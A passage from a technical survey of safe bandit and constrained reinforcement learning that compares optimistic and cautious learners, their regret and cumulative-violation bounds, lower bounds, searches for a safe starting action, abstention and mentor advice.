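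Let w be the width of the constraint's confidence interval at the action the learner plays. Some plausible constraint puts this action within the limit, and the true constraint value differs from the plausible one by at most w, so the action exceeds the limit by at most w. The best safe action x⋆ is also in the optimistic set, so the action played has at least as high an optimistic reward as x⋆, and the regret in the round is at most the width of the reward estimate. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the widths by order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so regret and cumulative violation are both at most of that order.

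Neither bound contains any slack. The one-number example shows why, although action 0 happens to be certified there and DOSS makes no use of it. Let s = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, so that the best safe action is 1/2. Over a million rounds, leaving out the early rounds and the random error in the estimate of μ, the two kinds of learner compare as follows:

- A learner that stays in the pessimistic set never breaks the limit but loses about 51,000 in reward.
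- DOSS loses no reward, because it always plays at least 1/2, but it exceeds the limit by about 10,000 in total. That is 0.01 per round, or a tenth of the limit.

In round t, both learners know the cost of their action only to within about 5/√t. DOSS exceeds the limit by this amount, while the cautious learner stays below it by the same amount. Each unit of cost the cautious learner leaves unused reduces its reward by 5 units, which is the reward gap of 0.5 divided by the slack of 0.1. A learner that is allowed to exceed the limit doesn't have to give up reward to stay below it, so this ratio doesn't appear in its bounds.

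The proofs reflect the same difference. LC-LUCB's proof has to compare the learner with a mixture of x⋆ and the known safe action, because x⋆ may not be available. DOSS can play x⋆ from the first round, so its proof needs no mixture.

### The same rule for other problems

When an adversary chooses the losses, the learner can likewise play the online algorithm's proposals without shrinking them. For this case, Lemma 4.4 of Sridharan and Yoo bounds the sum of the constraint values by the expression that multiplies κ* in their general regret bound. These values are signed, so rounds that satisfy the constraint can offset rounds that violate it. But the same expression also bounds the sum of the widths, which are never negative, so it limits the cumulative violation too.

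This avoids the problem in the half-space example, where a learner that must be safe in every round stays at the origin forever. At first every action might be safe, so a learner that plays from the optimistic set moves away from the origin at once. If its action turns out to be unsafe, the learner detects this from the readings and turns towards the edge of the safe half-space.

The rule also works for a list of unrelated arms. The learner can try any arm until it can conclude from the readings that the arm is unsafe. With unit noise, ruling out an arm that exceeds the limit by e takes about 1/e² pulls, times a logarithmic factor. The total violation from that arm is therefore about 1/e times the same factor. This total is smaller for arms further over the limit, even though each pull of them does more harm.

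### When small violations don't matter

Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result when the action set is a polytope, a region with flat faces. The best safe action is then normally a corner, where d constraints, some known and some unknown, hold with equality. DOSLB also plays corners, but they are corners of the region defined by a plausible version of the constraints.

Once the widths fall below a fixed gap Ξ, the learner can only choose a corner formed by the right constraints. It doesn't know exactly where that corner is, but it places the unknown constraints at the most favorable plausible position, so its action earns at least as much as x⋆. The regret is therefore only of order d² log²T/Ξ, while the cumulative violation is still of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This result requires any d constraints that meet at x⋆ to determine it uniquely.

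Chen and colleagues also add up only the part of each violation that exceeds a tolerance ε. This total is of order d² log²T/min(Ξ, ε), and the learner doesn't need to know ε. In the one-number example, violations of more than 0.01 stop after about 260,000 rounds.

They argue that many limits are not sharp. For example, in a drug trial, a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on the patient. The limit also applies only to the expected cost, so some patients already exceed it because of noise. This defense depends on harm rising gradually near the limit, so it fails for a structure that holds at one load and collapses at a slightly higher one.

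In a simulation with two-dimensional actions, 10,000 rounds and 30 runs, DOSLB's average regret was close to zero and its total violation was about 800, or 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. Safe-LTS, which started from a known safe action with slack 0.5, did not break the limit but lost more than 7,000 of a possible 20,000 in reward. This is a single problem, but it shows that caution can sacrifice a lot of reward even when the starting slack is large.

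### Regret or violation must reach √T

Chen and colleagues prove that, even when the learner may break the limit, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected regret or its expected cumulative violation is at least of order √T. In their example, the action is again a number x between 0 and 1 with reward x. The limit is 1/4 and the expected cost is ax, where a is either (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2 for a small κ.

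The best safe action is 1/(2(1 − κ)) in the first case and 1/(2(1 + κ)) in the second, and their midpoint is m = 1/(2(1 − κ²)).

- In the first case, every action below m loses at least κ/2.
- In the second case, every action from m upwards exceeds the limit by at least κ/4.

(The paper prints 2κ for both amounts and a different midpoint, but the order of the result is the same.)

If κ = 1/√T and the noise has standard deviation 1, the divergence between the two cases over T readings is at most 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of playing below m in the first case and the probability of playing m or more in the second add up to at least 1/2 in every round. So either the expected regret in the first case is at least √T/8 or the expected violation in the second is at least √T/16. Over a million rounds, these bounds are 125 for the regret and 62.5 for the violation.

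Action 0 has a slack of 1/4 in both cases, so plenty of slack doesn't remove this loss. The learner incurs √T regret because it can't locate the third corner, x⋆, precisely. The other corners, 0 and 1, are clearly worse or clearly unsafe, and in an ordinary linear bandit that separation would give regret that grows only logarithmically.

The bound allows the learner to incur the loss as either regret or violation of the limit. LC-LUCB never breaks the limit, so all of its loss is regret, while nearly all of DOSLB's loss is violation.

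### E-COLTS and R-COLTS

DOSS is hard to compute because the optimistic set is not convex. With m constraints, a standard approximation solves (2d)^(m+1) convex problems in every round, which is about 3.6 trillion when d and m are both 9. Gangrade and Saligrama developed two algorithms, E-COLTS and R-COLTS, that use random noise instead. Both perturb the estimates as S-COLTS does, but they play the best action for the perturbed problem without pulling it back towards a safe action.

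E-COLTS draws the noise once per round, and sometimes the perturbed constraints leave no feasible action. To make this rare, the algorithm spends some rounds cycling through a fixed set of widely spaced actions. It does this often enough that the number of exploratory rounds grows like √t, reaching order √(d³T) by round T. The cumulative violation is also of order √(d³T), up to logarithmic factors, so these rounds don't raise its order.

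This forced exploration makes the confidence width at every action shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/4). An action a with slack Γ(a) is sure to stay feasible once its width is below Γ(a)/3, which takes on the order of 1/Γ(a)⁴ rounds. This is 10,000 rounds for a slack of 0.1 and 160,000 for a slack of 0.05. The theorem multiplies 1/Γ(a)⁴ by d³ and by a factor that depends on the length of a and the spacing of the exploratory actions. The paper's summary table shortens this term to d/Γ(a)⁴.

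The factor 1 + Δ(a)/Γ(a) in E-COLTS's regret bound comes from a mixing step used only in the proof. The proof compares the current action with a good action from an earlier round. The current noise may have made that earlier action infeasible, so the proof mixes it with a strictly safe action, which restores feasibility but loses some reward. If no action has any slack, the theorem gives no guarantee.

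R-COLTS avoids this comparison by drawing the noise many times in each round. It solves the perturbed problem for each draw and plays the solution with the highest perturbed reward. For a failure probability of 0.05, it makes 90 draws in round 10,000, and the number of draws grows only logarithmically with the round number.

With probability at least 1/4, a single draw keeps x⋆ feasible and makes it look at least as good as it is. The chance that all 90 draws fail is below one in 100 billion. So in practically every round, the learner's action meets the perturbed constraints and has a perturbed reward at least as high as the true reward of x⋆. The regret and the violation in that round are then both at most the confidence width, widened to allow for the noise, and both totals are of order √(d³T).

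The proof assumes only that a safe action exists, not that any action is strictly safe, so R-COLTS works even if every safe action is exactly on the limit.

The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and a stands for any action with positive slack.

| Method | Assumption | Regret | Cumulative violation | Problems to solve in round t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | some action is safe | d√T | d√T | (2d)^(m+1), in an approximation that loses a factor √d |
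| E-COLTS | some action has positive slack | (1 + Δ(a)/Γ(a))√(d³T) + d³/Γ(a)⁴ | √(d³T) | one |
| R-COLTS | some action is safe | √(d³T) | √(d³T) | about 4 log(t²/δ) |

Gangrade and Saligrama simulated these methods with nine-dimensional actions and nine constraints for 50,000 rounds. With one draw per round and no forced exploration, the median regret was about 600, and the cumulative violation was roughly 3,300, or 0.066 per round against a limit of 0.27. One extra draw per round lowered the regret considerably but raised the violation slightly.

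The E-COLTS experiments used much less noise than the theorem requires. They also used a problem in which action 0 is always safe, so that every perturbed problem had a feasible action. They therefore don't test how E-COLTS performs when no action satisfies the perturbed constraints.

### Breaking the limit only at the start

A cumulative violation of order √T is small on average per round, but the learner can keep violating the constraint indefinitely. If some action has positive slack, the learner can instead find one first and play safely from then on.

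Suppose the safe action in the two-action problem is ρ below the limit τ and the unsafe one is ρ above it, so the largest slack is ρ. With unit noise, the learner needs about 2.7/ρ² readings of one action to tell with 95% confidence whether that action is safe. If it tests the unsafe one, it exceeds the limit by ρ each time, for a total of about 2.7/ρ. For ρ = 0.1, that is about 270 readings and a total violation of 27. The total violation doubles when the slack halves, but it doesn't grow with T.

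A similar search works in a linear bandit. The following argument is a derivation from the confidence sets and not a published theorem.

1. In each round, the learner plays the action with the lowest plausible cost. The action with the most slack has a true cost of τ − ρ, so the lowest plausible cost of the action played is at most that.
2. The learner stops when the confidence width at this action is at most half the distance from its lowest plausible cost to the limit. The action is then certified safe with a slack of at least ρ/2.
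3. Until then, the width is more than ρ/2 in every round. The squared widths sum to order d², up to logarithmic factors, so the search takes at most on the order of d²/ρ² rounds.
4. The violation in each of these rounds is at most the width. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most of order d²/ρ.

The learner doesn't need to know ρ in advance. After finding a starting action, it can run an algorithm such as LC-LUCB from there if the action set is convex. Its regret then depends on the largest slack ρ, because it could search for a good starting action.

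This doesn't contradict the √T lower bound, because after the search the learner has to stay a little below the limit, and the loss from doing so adds to its regret from then on.

### Testing whether any action is safe

The same search can show that no action is safe. Suppose that even the lowest-cost action exceeds the limit by e. In each round where the learner still finds an action whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit, the width at that action is at least e, and there can be at most on the order of d²/e² such rounds. After that, the optimistic set is empty, and the learner can report that the problem has no solution, with a small probability of error.

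If the lowest cost is exactly at the limit, neither test ever ends, so the learner can't tell whether the problem is barely feasible or barely infeasible. Similarly, a learner with zero slack can't finish measuring that slack. R-COLTS can still run, but it has no guarantee if the problem is infeasible.

### CSTRL-US

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for policies that act over an episode of H steps. Their learner has to balance several rewards, but it uses only the costs to search for a safe policy. A policy counts as safe if its expected costs meet the limits.

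The algorithm CSTRL-US begins with an estimation phase that runs two opposing procedures. One assigns weights to the constraints and moves weight towards those with the smallest margins. The other chooses policies that lower the weighted cost. If some policy has slack ρ under every constraint, then after t episodes the total margin on the tightest constraint is at least ρt minus a term of order √t. The phase ends when the observed total exceeds a threshold that also grows like √t, up to logarithmic factors. The learner then uses a mixture of the policies it has tried as its known safe policy, picking one at random at the start of each episode.

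Because a quantity proportional to ρt has to overtake one proportional to √t, the length t_s of the phase is at most of order

(H⁴S²A + nh²)/ρ²,

up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of constraints and h the number of steps that each constraint covers.

Theorem 19 in the paper states that, with high probability, the total violation is at most h·t_s and every policy after the estimation phase is safe. This bound doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but it quadruples when the largest slack is halved. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and one constraint that covers all of them, a slack of 1 gives an estimation phase of about 16 million episodes and a total violation of at most 160 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The actual total may be far smaller, because the bound assumes the worst possible violation in every episode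 of that phase. In the linear search above, where the width limits each violation, the total grows only as 1/ρ.

The slack also affects what the learner achieves afterwards. Li and colleagues bound the gap between the final policy and the best safe one, and for small ρ their bound is of order h²H³√(S³A)/(ρ²√T). The first analysis of S-OPS had a similar inverse-square dependence on the slack, which Zuo and Stradi later reduced to the first power.

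Chen and colleagues cite an earlier, weaker guarantee from Liu and colleagues for a learner that knows a value for the slack of some strictly safe action. From some round on, the learner's total cost so far stays within the total limit. Individual rounds may still exceed the per-round limit, because cautious rounds can offset dangerous ones in the total.

### Requiring only a safe answer

When trials do no harm, for example on a test bench, only the action the learner finally recommends may have to be safe. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for a finite set of actions. With high probability, its algorithm, BESIDE, returns an action that exceeds the safety limit by at most ε and whose reward is at most ε below that of the best safe action.

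A wrong candidate can be rejected either for being over the limit or for being worse than the best, so the number of trials depends on whichever is easier to show for each candidate. It takes few trials to reject a candidate that looks excellent but is far over the limit, or one that is barely over the limit but much worse than the best. But it can take on the order of 1/ε² trials to reject a candidate that is neither clearly over the limit nor clearly worse than the best, even if it is well within the limit.

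Slack matters here too, because the learner can dismiss a candidate as inferior only after showing that a better one is safe. If the best candidate has very little slack, the learner needs many trials to certify it and can't use it to rule out others until then.

The answer may exceed the limit by up to ε. A user who can't accept this could run BESIDE with the limit lowered by ε. The answer is then safe with high probability if at least one candidate has a slack of ε or more. Its reward is close to that of the best candidate with this much slack, which may be well below the reward of the best safe candidate.

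### Abstaining

If even one serious violation is unacceptable, the learner needs an option that is safe from the start. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner can abstain, which always earns 0 and is therefore a certified safe action. But abstaining gives the learner no information about the alternative, which is to commit to an existing policy, just as playing the safe arm in a bandit with unrelated arms gives no information about the other arms.

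The learner therefore also needs to know something about committing. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive reward at one familiar input, the origin, and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If the learner knew that the reward at the origin was at least 0.5 and that L was 0.1, it could commit at any input within a distance of 5 from the origin without an expected loss. SafeOpt applies the same rule to actions, with the slack of a certified action in place of the reward at the origin. A smaller reward at the origin limits exploration more, just as a smaller slack does.

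The paper's own algorithm takes somewhat more risk. It defines a trusted region around the origin and commits inside it unless the evidence already shows that committing is harmful. The region grows with the number of rounds, and its size limits how bad a single mistake can be. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero. The regret bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs, so it is useful mainly in low dimensions.

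Abstention doesn't help if every input is unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut consider runs of T rounds in which all inputs are at distance T from the origin. In the first of two cases, committing earns 1 at all of these inputs. In the second, it earns 1 − LT. The learner can't tell which case it is in without committing. A learner that never commits has regret T in the first case, and one that commits at least once has regret at least LT − 1 in the second. If both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2, so it grows at least linearly in T.

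The model also assumes that abstaining is harmless for every input. That may be true of a recommendation system that can decline to answer, but a car in moving traffic can't always stop safely.

### Asking for help

A mentor can supply the missing certificate by telling the learner which action is safe. In the two-action problem, one correct answer is enough. If the mentor is wrong with probability q, a learner that follows the advice breaks the limit with probability q, so the advice can support a guarantee with failure probability δ only if q is at most δ.

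According to Liaw and Plaut, a growing number of papers prove regret bounds for learners that ask a mentor a limited number of questions, in problems where some mistakes are irreversible. These results assume a capable mentor is available when the learner needs one, which Liaw and Plaut argue may be impractical with many systems in use. They add that a system may have to act safely on its own before help arrives.

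The advice is more useful if the action the mentor names has slack. Without slack, the learner may have to ask again before it can try anything else.
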